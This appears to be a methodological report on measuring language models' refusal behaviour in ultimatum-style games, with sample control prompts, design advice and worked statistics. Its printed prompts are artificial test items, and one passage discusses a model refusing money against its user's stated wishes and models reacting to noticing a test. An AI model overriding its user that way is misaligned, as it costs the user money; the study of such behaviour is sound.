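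The amount a responder removes helps show their motive. Someone who dislikes inequality would remove €20, which leaves both players with €10. Removing all €30 leaves the proposer €10 behind the responder, so the outcome is unequal again, which suggests spite or harsh punishment. If responders can only remove everything or nothing, as in Hilbig and Thielmann's second study, someone who wants equality has to remove more than they want to, and is difficult to distinguish from someone spiteful.

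The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts these choices poorly. Equalising costs participants nothing, so under the model everyone with a positive envy weight should remove at least €20, and exactly €20 if they also mind being ahead. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt suggested, 70 percent of people have a positive envy weight, yet only 29 percent of these participants removed anything. Perhaps people who refuse a bad deal still hesitate to take money away from someone else. The game was also hypothetical, so participants may have chosen what looked kind.

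A spiteful responder would destroy the proposer's money even after an equal offer. An experimenter can therefore test for spite by repeating the game with a €20–€20 split, where a responder who removes money cannot be objecting to unfairness.

### Do selfish people refuse more?

Most researchers expect fair-minded people to refuse a bad offer, but nasty people might refuse it too. Hilbig and Thielmann (2025) tested this with the Dark Factor of Personality, or D, which is meant to capture what traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism have in common. People high in D pursue their own benefit while disregarding or even enjoying the harm to others, and hold beliefs that justify this. Participants rated 70 statements, such as "My own pleasure is all that matters", and then imagined playing a game with a stranger.

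*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) uses these results as the human benchmark for language models given prompts describing different levels of D. It counts 4,166 people, but only 2,087 of them were responders, and the other 2,079 were proposers. Each responder considered a single offer of €8 out of €40, and 81 percent accepted it.

Ferraz and colleagues write in some passages that people high in D accept unfair offers more readily, and in others that they punish such offers more. The 2026 journal version has the same inconsistency. The second claim is correct, because Hilbig and Thielmann counted acceptance as the prosocial choice in the original study and found that people high in D made fewer prosocial choices in every game, which means they refused more.

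The effect is large. Each additional standard deviation in a person's D score lowers the odds of accepting by about 60 percent. If the scores follow a bell curve, people one standard deviation below the average refuse about 7 percent of the time, people at the average about 16 percent, and people one standard deviation above it about 32 percent. On the same assumption, people with above-average scores account for roughly three quarters of all refusals.

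This makes it hard to treat a high refusal rate as a sign of fairness. Among proposers, each additional standard deviation of D roughly halved the odds of offering an equal split. So people high in D were less willing both to make fair offers and to accept unfair ones, though different people played the two roles, so this is a pattern across groups. Such people may care a lot about being treated unfairly and very little about treating others unfairly, which the Fehr-Schmidt model would represent as a high α and a low β. That is still a concern about the division of money, but it is not what most people mean by caring about fairness. A high D score may also go with spite, which a single ultimatum offer cannot distinguish from one-sided envy.

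This result calls for some caution. No money was at stake, and dark traits tend to have larger effects in hypothetical games than in paid ones. The participants were volunteers on a website that offers visitors feedback on their own dark traits. The questionnaire also asks about forgiveness, with statements such as "I tend to forgive the wrongs I have suffered", so some of the correlation with refusing is built in. An earlier meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues found weak or inconsistent links between individual dark traits and responders' choices, perhaps because greed pushes people with these traits to accept while a desire to retaliate pushes them to refuse.

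There is also evidence that some people refuse offers out of concern for fairness. Buskens and colleagues measured a brain signal that appears about a quarter of a second after an offer and seems to reflect a violated expectation. Unfair offers in the ultimatum game produced a stronger signal in people who placed more weight on others' payoffs, and the signal helped predict refusals. Two responders can therefore refuse the same €8 for nearly opposite reasons. To distinguish these reasons, a tester should also have each responder divide money as a dictator. A responder who refuses €8 but keeps everything as a dictator is not defending a general norm of fair division.

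### What each motive predicts

The table gives the predicted response to an 80–20 split for a responder who refuses it in the ordinary ultimatum game and has only one motive for doing so. "Worse alternative" means the proposer's only other option was to keep everything. In the last column, the responder keeps the $20 regardless and may destroy any part of the proposer's $80.

| Motive | Split drawn at random | Worse alternative | Private impunity game | Free reduction |
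|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of unequal splits | Refuses as before | Refuses as before | Accepts | Removes $60 |
| Anger at intention | Accepts | Mostly accepts | Accepts, unless anger overrides consequences | Removes some or all |
| Spite | Refuses as before | Refuses as before | Accepts | Removes $80 |
| Self-image | Probably accepts | Probably accepts | Refuses | Little reason to remove any |
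| Confusion | Refuses as before | Refuses as before | Refuses as before | No clear pattern |

The predictions for self-image are the least certain because they depend on what a person finds humiliating. Someone who regards any small share as beneath them has a reason to refuse even a random split, but someone who feels insulted only by another person's choice does not.

No single column is enough to identify why a responder refuses. A dislike of unequal splits and spite predict the same behaviour in every column except the last, and confusion predicts the same behaviour as both in the columns before the impunity game. Real responders also have more than one motive, so the useful measure is how much the refusal rate changes from one game to the next. Suppose a model refuses 40 percent of 80–20 offers in the ordinary game, 38 percent when chance sets the split, and 3 percent in the private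 impunity game. Anger at the proposer's intention and confusion could explain little of its behaviour, and the free reduction would show whether it prefers equality or maximum damage.

### A control prompt for a language model

The following prompt puts a model in the private impunity game:

> You are taking part in an experiment with one other person. You will not meet or deal with each other again. The experimenter gave the other person $100 to divide between the two of you. The other person could choose any split and proposes to keep $80 and give you $20.
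>
> If you accept, you receive $20 and the other person receives $80. If you refuse, you receive $0 and the other person still receives $80. The other person will not learn what you chose.
>
> Reply with one word, ACCEPT or REFUSE.

To interpret the answer, the tester needs two more versions. One changes the last sentence of the second paragraph to "The other person will learn what you chose", which gives the ordinary impunity game. The other keeps that change and also has the other person receive $0 after a refusal, which gives the ultimatum game. The ultimatum and impunity games differ only in what the proposer loses, and the impunity game and the private version differ only in what the proposer knows. If the tester changed both at once, refusals could fall because refusing no longer punished the proposer or because it no longer sent a message.

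The same text works for the random split if it adds a sentence saying that a computer drew the division at random and the other person had no say in it. The $80 should still go to a person, to avoid the problem that makes Sanfey's computer offers hard to interpret.

The tester can ask the model in separate conversations how much each player receives after a refusal. Asking in the same conversation could draw attention to the payoffs and change the decision. A model that gets this wrong has not understood the game, so its refusals aren't evidence of any preference. Half the runs should also list REFUSE before ACCEPT, in case the model tends to choose whichever word comes first.

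With 150 runs of each version, a difference as large as the one Buskens and colleagues found, 33.3 against 6.5 percent, would be about six times its standard error. A difference between 40 and 30 percent would be less than twice its standard error, so detecting a difference that small would take several hundred runs per version.

Experimenters can also ask responders for a threshold instead of a decision about one offer. Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) asked people for their minimum acceptable offer in both the ultimatum game and an impunity game in which the proposer never learns the responder's decision. A responder who cares only about money, or about money and equality, has no reason to set a positive minimum in the impunity game. A model that sets a $30 minimum in both games is probably repeating a number it associates with fairness, because in the impunity game that minimum can only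 lose it money and make the split less equal.

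## Making refusal costly and the game truly one-shot

The control prompts above offer a model $20 that nobody actually pays. A refusal is informative only if the responder loses something by refusing and expects no later gain from it. Experimenters meet these conditions with human subjects by using real cash and pairing them with strangers they will not meet again. With a language model, the tester has to create both conditions in text and then check that the text established them.

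### What a model can give up

Language models cannot receive money, so experimenters can only describe payment in the prompt. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published experiments and found that four described a payment scheme, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks. They recommend including one, mainly to make the results comparable with human data, but suspect that removing it would change little. In their own budgeting tasks, mentioning hypothetical pay did not substantially affect how consistently four models chose. This is only indirect evidence about refusals, because a model can choose consistently without caring about the money.

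There are at least five ways to attach a cost to refusing.

| What refusing forfeits | What a refusal suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated dollars | The model ranks "no deal" above this split in a described situation | Nobody loses anything |
| Stated dollars, with an instruction to maximise them | Something outweighed the instruction, or the model made a mistake | A model that accepts may only be obeying |
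| Points towards a task score | The model gives up apparent success at its task | The score is usually as fictional as the dollars |
| Real money for a user or charity | The model lets someone else lose money over an unfair split | The model may be guessing what that person wants |
| Reward during training | The learned behaviour sacrifices the quantity that shaped it | The reward may itself include fairness |

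Training reward works better as a stake for agents that learn by trial and error than for chatbots that are already trained. For chatbots, the main choice is whether to tell the model to maximise its payoff. This instruction makes a refusal more striking, but it can also hide a fairness preference, because a model that dislikes the split may accept it to follow orders, so it is best to run both versions. If a model refuses 40 percent of $20 offers without the instruction and none with it, the instruction was enough to override whatever caused the refusals.

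### Whether stated payoffs affect choices

Models respond to stated points when nothing else is at stake. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to maximise their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, where the number chosen was the number of points received. Every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would cause a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly kept choosing 3 when the pain was mild and switched once it passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level. In a second experiment, the researchers instead told the models that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. GPT-4o gave up a point when the stated pleasure was intense enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

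A threshold of this kind shows that a model responds to the size of a stated loss, but not that the loss matters to the model. Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models may represent in detail how pain and pleasure motivate people, and they do not offer the experiment as a test of sentience. Similarly, a model could learn from text that people find $40 harder to turn down than $5, and refuse $40 less often, even if the money doesn't matter to it.

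Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested the effect of payoffs in the ultimatum game itself. Twelve models played as responders and faced offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, with 20 games at each offer. Responders received nothing for refusing in the ordinary version and 40 points in the altered version. In the altered version, a responder maximizing its points should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Only one model, the only one trained specifically to reason, had its threshold at 40. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never developed a threshold.

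Missing 40 exactly is not necessarily a mistake, because a responder may also care about equality. Suppose the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal. If *s* is the offer in points, a Fehr-Schmidt responder refuses when:

*s* − α(100 − 2*s*) < 40 − 40β

*s* < (100α + 40(1 − β))/(1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the threshold rises from 25 points in the ordinary game to 40 in the altered one. With α = 1 and the same β, it rises from 33.3 to 43.3. Because β is always below 1, the payment should raise the threshold of every such responder. If a model's threshold stays the same or falls, the formula cannot describe how the model responds to the stated points. However, the models in this study were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off optional reasoning in some of them, so larger models may do better.

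A tester can also raise the cost of refusing without changing the gap between the players. Suppose each player gets a $30 bonus if the responder accepts. An 80–20 split then pays $110 and $50, so the gap is still $60, but refusing costs the responder $50 instead of $20. A responder with α = 0.5 refuses this split without the bonus. With the bonus, accepting is worth 50 − 30 = 20, so the responder should accept. A model that refuses equally often at every bonus is probably reacting to the 80–20 split as a familiar pattern. If the refusal rate falls, the higher cost may be the reason, but so may the responder's larger share of the total, which the bonus raises from 20 to 31 percent.

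There is some evidence that models give stated dollars little weight in fairness games. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) had models divide a pot as dictators, who would keep everything if the other player refused. Most models still offered close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference. Cook and colleagues interpret this as a stable dislike of inequality. When they fitted a version of the Fehr-Schmidt model, the weight on being ahead was above 1 for eight of nine models. (They call this weight α, but it corresponds to β here.) Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out such values because they imply that a player would throw money away to reduce a lead. It seems at least as plausible that the models cared little about the dollars.

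Yet the same models often acted as if money mattered when the researchers presented the game as a currency trade, in which a trader could offer a buyer a discount. Offers shifted towards zero, and those of the two Llama 4 models fell to zero. Whether a stated payoff influences a model's choices therefore depends heavily on how the game is presented.

Choosing an outcome is also different from being motivated by it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups of people or animals. The choices were coherent, and a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94 percent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. If the rankings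 reflected something like desires, the models should have written better when winning would fund an outcome they ranked highly.

Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an instruction to try harder won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models could do better work. They also took the promised outcomes into account in at least some cases, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against entries with no cause attached.

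The responder's decision in the ultimatum game resembles the first stage of this experiment because it is a choice between two described outcomes. A model that always refuses $20 ranks the two descriptions consistently, but this does not show that it would work to obtain the $20 or to avoid the unfair split.

Experiments with tips are consistent with this but less informative. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful overall effect on difficult academic benchmarks, although answers to individual questions sometimes changed a lot. The tips ranged from $1,000 to a trillion dollars, according to Search Engine Journal. But models may already perform as well as they can on benchmark questions, in which case no incentive could help.

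*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. Models reported more motivation for some tasks than for others. They tended to choose the tasks they rated higher, and they put more effort into those tasks and performed better on them. This does not contradict Zhou and Ackerman, who kept the task fixed and changed only what success would bring. A model might also rate a task as motivating partly because it is good at it. Together, the studies support reporting that a model "refused a stated $20" rather than that it "gave up $20".

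### When a user bears the cost

A tester can make the loss real by having the model bargain for a person who will actually be paid, so that refusing $20 costs that person $20. But the model may then refuse because it thinks the person would want it to, or because it thinks a representative should. Cook and colleagues found that such roles can greatly affect how models divide money in the dictator game. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 percent when it advised the player who divided the pot, but offered about 44 percent when it played that role itself.

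Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found no clear sign that people object when a language model gives up its user's money on principle, though they had predicted such an objection. They asked 1,505 people from a representative US sample how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each possible split, from 0 to 10 out of 10. Some participants rated refusals by a human responder, and others rated those by a language model acting for a human. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings measure what people believe the shared norm to be.

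Overall, the ratings for models and humans did not differ significantly (z = −1.37, p = 0.171). On a scale from −1 to 1, refusing an offer of 2 out of 10 was rated 0.088 lower for a model than for a human, while refusing 4 out of 10 was rated 0.015 higher. No difference at any offer was significant after correction for multiple tests. These results do not rule out mild disapproval when a model refuses a very low offer, since models had slightly lower ratings at four of the five lowest offers. The participants also weren't losing money, and a user who had just lost $20 might be less understanding.

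Since people seem to accept such refusals, a model that refuses for a user may be following a norm it learned about representatives. The tester can separate this from the model's own ranking by varying the user's request. In one version the user leaves the decision entirely to the model, and in another the user asks for as much money as possible. Refusing in the second version is harder to explain as service to the user because it goes against their stated wishes, and it would be a serious fault in a commercial assistant.

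### Removing the future

Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, shows how easily a hope of later gain can look like concern for fairness. Two copies of GPT-4 divided $100 in each of five rounds, keeping the same roles and partner throughout. Every prompt told the player to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs and thinks strategically, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Guo ran 100 games for each of the four pairings of these traits, giving 400 responder decisions per round.

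When a selfish proposer met a fair responder, the responder refused 17.8 percent of offers, close to the human average of about 16 percent. But the timing of refusals suggests that GPT-4 did not have human-like fairness preferences. Across all pairings, responders refused twice in the first round, 72 times in the third, and once in the last. If they had refused because they disliked unequal splits, there is no obvious reason for them to have almost stopped when the game was about to end.

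GPT-4's written reasoning is consistent with this. In all 72 third-round refusals, the responder expressed hope of better offers later, and in about 80 percent of them it also mentioned that offers had been getting worse. Hope of later gains could also lead a responder to accept. In the first two rounds, responders accepted 158 offers of $30 or less, and in about two thirds of these cases they expected better offers to follow. In the last two rounds, they accepted 322 such offers, but they expected an improvement in only about 10 percent of cases and mentioned that few rounds remained in about 80 percent.

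Guo used GPT-4 to classify these statements and checked a random sample by hand. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice, but here the pattern of refusals across rounds supports the stated reasons. The experiment also shows that the first round of a repeated game cannot replace a one-shot game, because GPT-4 hardly ever refused in the first round, when four more rounds remained.

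To keep each game one-shot, a tester should start a new conversation for every decision. A language model answers from the text in its conversation, so earlier offers affect later answers. Ten offers in one chat amount to a ten-round game, even if the prompt describes each as one-shot, because the model can compare each offer with the last and may answer as if more will follow. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping related questions in a single conversation, since this is closer to how people take part in experiments and some small models choose less consistently when they answer everything at once. That is good advice for budgeting tasks but not for one-shot games. The tester should also turn off any memory feature that carries information between chats.

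The prompt should state that this is the only decision, that the players will never deal with each other again, and that no future partner will learn what the responder chose. Saying only "this is a one-shot game" is worse, because it leaves the model to infer the consequences and makes the game look like a textbook example.

Some models will misunderstand even a clear prompt. *LLM economicus?* (2024) gave nine models a competence test on each game and analysed only those that passed. Three failed the test for the ultimatum game. Such a test should cover the rules and never mark a decision as right or wrong. If refusing $20 counted as an error, the test would exclude the models the experiment is meant to find.

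In a separate conversation with the same prompt, the tester can ask the model how many decisions the responder will make after this one and who will find out about the choice. The tester can then compare the one-shot prompt with a version that announces four more rounds against the same proposer. If the model answered the questions correctly and refuses equally often in both versions, strategic reasons probably explain little of its behaviour. If "future offers" or "sending a signal" appears in the model's reasoning in the one-shot version, the prompt has failed in those runs.

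### When the model knows the game

A model may recognise the ultimatum game and reproduce material about it from its training data. This could bias the results toward acceptance or refusal, because textbooks contain both the theoretical prediction that responders accept any positive offer and the human refusals that contradict it.

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), which introduced the NegotiationArena test platform, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues offered GPT-4 every whole amount from 0 to 10 out of 10, with 20 trials for each. GPT-4 accepted nearly every positive offer and sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name in its reasoning, so it seems to have relied on the theory.

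Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn. Player 1 made an offer, player 2 replied with a counter-offer, and player 1 ended the game by accepting or refusing it. This last decision had the same payoffs as in the ordinary game, but GPT-4, now playing as player 1, was less likely to accept smaller counter-offers. The researchers conclude that it had learned the rational answer to the classic game without fully generalising it.

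That is a reasonable interpretation, but the extra turn did more than make the game look less familiar. Player 1 had started with all the money and already made a proposal, so a low counter-offer may have seemed more insulting. GPT-4 may also have been confused. In other games on the platform, models had trouble with the rule that accepting a trade ended the game, and Claude 2.1 once agreed to hand over $10 it did not have. The result does not show which change made GPT-4 refuse, but it does show that near-total acceptance in the standard game is weak evidence of how a model treats unfair offers elsewhere.

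The reasoning that Cook and colleagues collected contains similar signs of recitation. Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40 percent was that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. Gemma 3 offered almost nothing, reasoning that the other player would prefer something to nothing. In the game they were playing, a refusal would have given them the whole pot, so the chance of acceptance was no reason to offer anything, though both arguments would make sense in an ultimatum game.

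Disguising the game is the natural remedy, but the disguise must not change what is fair. The currency trade moved models away from the academic literature, according to Cook and colleagues, who looked at their reasoning. It also replaced two people sharing a windfall with a trader and an institutional buyer, and few people think a trader should give half of a position away. The shift towards selfish offers could come from either change. A better disguise keeps two strangers with equal claims to the money and changes the story, the amounts and the names of the options:

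> A neighbourhood lottery has set aside $730 for two residents who have never met. It drew both names at random, then drew one of the two to fill in a form dividing the money. You are the other resident. The form gives you $146 and the first resident $584. The lottery will pay these amounts only if you sign the form. If you decline, neither of you will receive anything. This is your only decision. The lottery will not run again, the two of you will never have any contact, and nobody else will learn what you chose. Reply with one word, SIGN or DECLINE.

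The responder is offered 20 percent, as in an 80–20 split of $100. The tester should run the standard wording alongside the disguised version, and preferably a second disguise, because any single story may have its own effect. Bin Tareaf's benchmark goes further: one version changes only the story, another also changes the numbers, and in a third the familiar behaviour is no longer advantageous.

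To check whether a disguise works, the tester can show the same text to the model in a separate conversation and ask whether it corresponds to a known experiment. Bin Tareaf also asks this question outside the game, so that it cannot affect the decision. The tester can include stories that are not based on any experiment, since a model may answer "yes" to everything. A model that recognises the lottery story as an ultimatum game may still play naturally, so the tester also needs to check whether recognition changes its choices. Bin Tareaf includes a condition that names the game in the prompt. If a model declines 30 percent of the time with the lottery story and 5 percent when the same story begins with "This is an ultimatum game", the name alone can change its behaviour, and the result with the standard wording is hard to trust.

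Models that write out their reasoning sometimes remark that the situation is hypothetical or a test. These remarks matter for cost as well as recognition, because a model that treats the $146 as imaginary does not think it loses anything by refusing. The tester should count the remarks and report the refusal rate separately for runs with and without them. Deleting the runs with remarks could distort the result, since a model may be more likely to comment on the test when it is about to refuse. That tendency could also distort a comparison of the two groups, so a stronger check is to tell the model in a random half of the runs that the situation is a test and see whether its refusal rate changes. In the other half, a model may doubt the story without saying so, and a one-word answer gives no evidence either way.

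## Measuring the lowest offer a model accepts

Once the prompt makes refusal costly and the game one-shot, the tester has to choose how to get the model's decision. There are four common methods: asking for the acceptance threshold outright, presenting many different offers, presenting a single unfair offer, and reading the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. These methods differ in cost and in what they leave out, so comparing results across them is risky.

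### The threshold question

Asking a model directly for its lowest acceptable offer takes few queries because each answer gives a complete threshold. Wang and colleagues explain the game to the model, with $100 to divide, and ask for "the minimal amount in the proposal that you would accept". *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks for AI models, uses almost the same wording.

A model asked for the lowest offer it would accept may not stick to its answer when an actual offer arrives. It also may not have a single cutoff. A model that rejects 60 percent but accepts less, or that accepts and refuses at random, will still name a number. The question also resembles haggling, where a seller asked for their lowest price has a reason to name a higher one. Neither prompt specifies whether the proposer will see the model's answer before making an offer. The tester can fix this by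 adding that the proposer has already sealed an offer in an envelope, and that the deal goes through only if the offer is at least as high as the model's answer.

Including an example in the prompt may also affect the lowest offer a model accepts. Wang and colleagues include one in which the proposer offers $40 and the model accepts, whereas *BehaviorBench* has none. The example could just clarify the rules, or it could pull answers towards $40. Wang and colleagues did not test this in the ultimatum game. In their budgeting tasks, removing a similar example affected how consistently models divided money with another player, but not how consistently they chose between risky accounts.

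GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered the threshold question at their default temperatures until each had given 100 valid answers. GPT-4o named $1 every time. On average, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen named lower amounts than a human comparison group (p < 0.01 for all three), but DeepSeek did not.

GPT-4o nevertheless passed what Wang and colleagues call a Turing test. They repeatedly drew one answer from the model and one from the human group, and checked which was more common among people. A model passes if its answer is at least as common as the person's in more than half of the draws, so a model that always gives the same popular answer does well. Passing implies that $1 is a fairly common answer among people, but not that GPT-4o's answers vary as people's do.

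Wang and colleagues then replaced the open answer with 21 options, from $0 to $100 in steps of $5. They did this for both roles in the ultimatum game and for three other games, which gave 20 combinations of model and decision. Answers changed significantly in 11 of the 20. This count covers all the games, so it does not show how far the responders' thresholds moved. For GPT-4o as responder, some change was unavoidable because $1 was not on the list. If it chose $5, it would seem to refuse offers of $1 to $4, and if it chose $0, it would seem willing to accept an offer of $0.

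Fourteen persona prompts changed answers in 36 percent of comparisons across the games and in 52 percent of those involving the responder's threshold, the most sensitive of the five decisions. Wang and colleagues recommend using open answers where possible and leaving out personas unless the research is about them. All four models are now old, so their thresholds are less interesting than how easily the format changed their answers.

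### The offer sweep

In an offer sweep, the tester puts each offer to the model many times, always in a fresh conversation, and records how often it accepts. This takes more runs. Bin Tareaf's sweep of nine offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 out of 100) took 180 games per model for each version of the game.

Bin Tareaf fixed these offers in advance because the same model otherwise played both roles. If a model offers only 40 or 50 as proposer, it never faces a low offer as responder, so a refusal rate of zero is no evidence of how it would respond to a low offer.

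The tester should report results separately for each offer, because an overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model has a threshold. Suppose one model refuses everything below 30 and accepts everything else, while another refuses a third of all offers at random. On Bin Tareaf's schedule, the first model refuses 10, 20 and 25, which are three of the nine offers, so both models refuse 33 percent overall. The distinction matters in practice because three of Bin Tareaf's models had no threshold.

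A sweep also can't locate the threshold more precisely than the spacing between offers allows. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Gemma-7B divide pools of 2 to 10 units in whole units, repeating each configuration 100 times. They define the threshold as the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. It was close to 1 unit, the smallest positive offer possible, and they estimated an envy weight α of about 0.45.

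However, one unit is 10 percent of a pool of 10 but a third of a pool of 3. For a pool of *N* units, the formula α = *t*/(1 − 2*t*) turns a threshold of one unit into:

α = (1/*N*)/(1 − 2/*N*) = 1/(*N* − 2)

If the lowest offer a model accepts is one unit, the formula gives an α of 1 for a pool of 3 and 0.125 for a pool of 10, with an average of 0.34 over the eight pools from 3 to 10. (The formula breaks down for a pool of 2, where one unit is an equal split.) A model with no envy would accept one unit every time and get the same values. Much of the estimated α of 0.45 may therefore come from limiting offers to whole units, and a larger sum or smaller units would give a better estimate.

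### A single unfair offer

Many experiments use only one offer, such as $20 out of $100. If a model rejects every offer below some threshold and accepts the rest, its reply shows only whether that threshold is above 20 percent. Models with thresholds of 21 and 49 percent would both refuse, and lowering a model's threshold from 45 to 25 percent would not change its reply.

A single offer is still useful for control games, and it works best near the threshold. If a model always accepts $20 in the ordinary game, no control game can make it refuse $20 less often. A short sweep is therefore worth running first to find an offer that the model accepts only some of the time.

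### The answer's token probabilities

With some models, the tester can read the probability of each possible answer instead of sampling. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the dictator game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the average amount.

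The same approach works for a decision about one offer. Suppose that, after reading a $20 offer, a model gives ACCEPT a probability of 18 percent, REFUSE 72 percent and everything else 10 percent. The acceptance rate among valid answers is 18/90, or 20 percent. Sampling 50 answers instead would estimate this rate with a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. The probabilities can also reveal a 0.1 percent chance of refusal, which 100 runs would usually miss.

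The tester should report the 10 percent that the rescaling discards, because a model that puts most of its probability on other words has not really answered. Averages also need care, because a model that is equally likely to give $1 or $50 as its threshold has an average of $25.50, an amount it never gives. Measuring word probabilities is also a poor fit for models that reason before they answer. The reasoning may have determined the answer before the model reaches ACCEPT or REFUSE, so the tester has to sample many chains of reasoning anyway.

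| Method | Runs needed | What the tester learns | What the tester can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold question | About 100 | The cutoff the model names | Replies to actual offers that contradict it |
| Offer sweep | Several hundred | The acceptance rate at each offer | Changes between the offers tested |
| One unfair offer | 50 to 150 | The refusal rate at that offer | How far away the threshold is |
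| Token probabilities | One per offer | The probability of each answer | The effect of reasoning before the answer |

### Calculating a threshold from a sweep

Suppose a tester offers a model $10, $20, $30 and $40 out of $100, with 50 runs at each offer:

| Offer | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| $20 | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| $30 | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| $40 | 50 of 50 | 100% |

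There is no sharp cutoff here, so a natural choice is the offer that the model would accept half the time. One way to find it is to fit a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *x* is the offer, *m* is the midpoint and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives a straight line:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = *k*(*x* − *m*)

At $20, the left side is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. At $30, it is ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.386. The line rises by 2.77 over $10, so *k* is 0.277. It crosses zero halfway between the two offers, so *m* is $25. This curve predicts an acceptance rate of 1.5 percent at $10, or less than one acceptance in 50 runs, which is consistent with the zero in the table. Statistical software would fit all four points together and find a slightly steeper curve, with *k* about 0.31. The midpoint would still be $25 because the data are symmetrical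 around it.

The tester can also average the steps, which requires no curve. The acceptance rate rises by 20 points between $10 and $20, by 60 points between $20 and $30, and by 20 points between $30 and $40. Placing each rise at the middle of its interval gives:

0.2 × $15 + 0.6 × $25 + 0.2 × $35 = $25

The standard error of this estimate is about $0.80. Averaging works only if the acceptance rate starts at 0 and ends at 100 percent. If the model had accepted 10 of 50 offers at $10, the steps would add up to only 80 percent, and the tester would need to add lower offers. The logistic curve can't give a single threshold if acceptance jumps from 0 of 50 at $20 to 50 of 50 at $30, because infinitely many steep curves fit equally well. The tester can then say only that the threshold lies between $20 and $30.

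The definition of the threshold affects the result more than the choice between these two calculations. Corazzini and colleagues used the lowest tested offer accepted more than half the time, which is $30 in this example. The lowest offer that the model always accepts is $40. The same 200 answers can therefore give thresholds of $25, $30 and $40, which imply envy weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 2.

### How much repeated runs can prove

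If a model accepts $20 in all 100 runs, it may still refuse occasionally. Let *p* be its true chance of refusing. The probability of seeing no refusals in 100 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this to 5 percent gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model never refuses an offer in 100 runs, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That limit rises to about 6 percent with 50 runs and about 14 percent with the 20 games that Bin Tareaf ran at each offer.

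More runs make this estimate more precise, but they do not add subjects. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic test as having 40 agents, but the agents are copies of one model that differ only in an ID such as A1 or A2. If 30 of them accept an offer, the result is an estimate of one model's acceptance rate with one prompt. The copies are not a population even if their answers vary as much as people's do. In the games that Wang and colleagues ran, the answers of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, varied almost as much as people's did (0.218 against 0.231, measured as the standard deviation divided by the range of possible answers).

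To learn how a model behaves in general, the tester has to vary the prompt's wording. Suppose ten versions of a prompt, with 200 runs each, give midpoints with a standard deviation of $6. The standard error of their average is 6/√10, or about $1.90. Pooling all 2,000 runs and ignoring the wording would give a standard error of about $0.25, which is far too small. Running each version another thousand times would hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of wordings. Similarly, a claim about language models in general needs a sample of models.

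Runs can also fail to be independent. Wang and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, so that others can reproduce the results. But if every run uses the same seed, the model may repeat one answer 100 times. In some of their trials, Fan and colleagues avoided this by calculating a different seed for each offer and agent, which keeps the results reproducible. The tester should also switch off any cache that returns saved answers to repeated prompts.

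### Do stated thresholds match replies to actual offers?

In experiments on people, subjects either say in advance what they would do in each situation (the strategy method) or react to what has happened (direct response). A threshold question, which asks for the lowest offer the responder would accept, is a form of the strategy method. Two recent comparisons of the methods, both in games other than the ultimatum game, give mixed results.

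*Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) found no significant difference in cooperation between advance plans and live choices (p = 0.236). But the live choices came later in the same experiment, so practice could have masked a difference.

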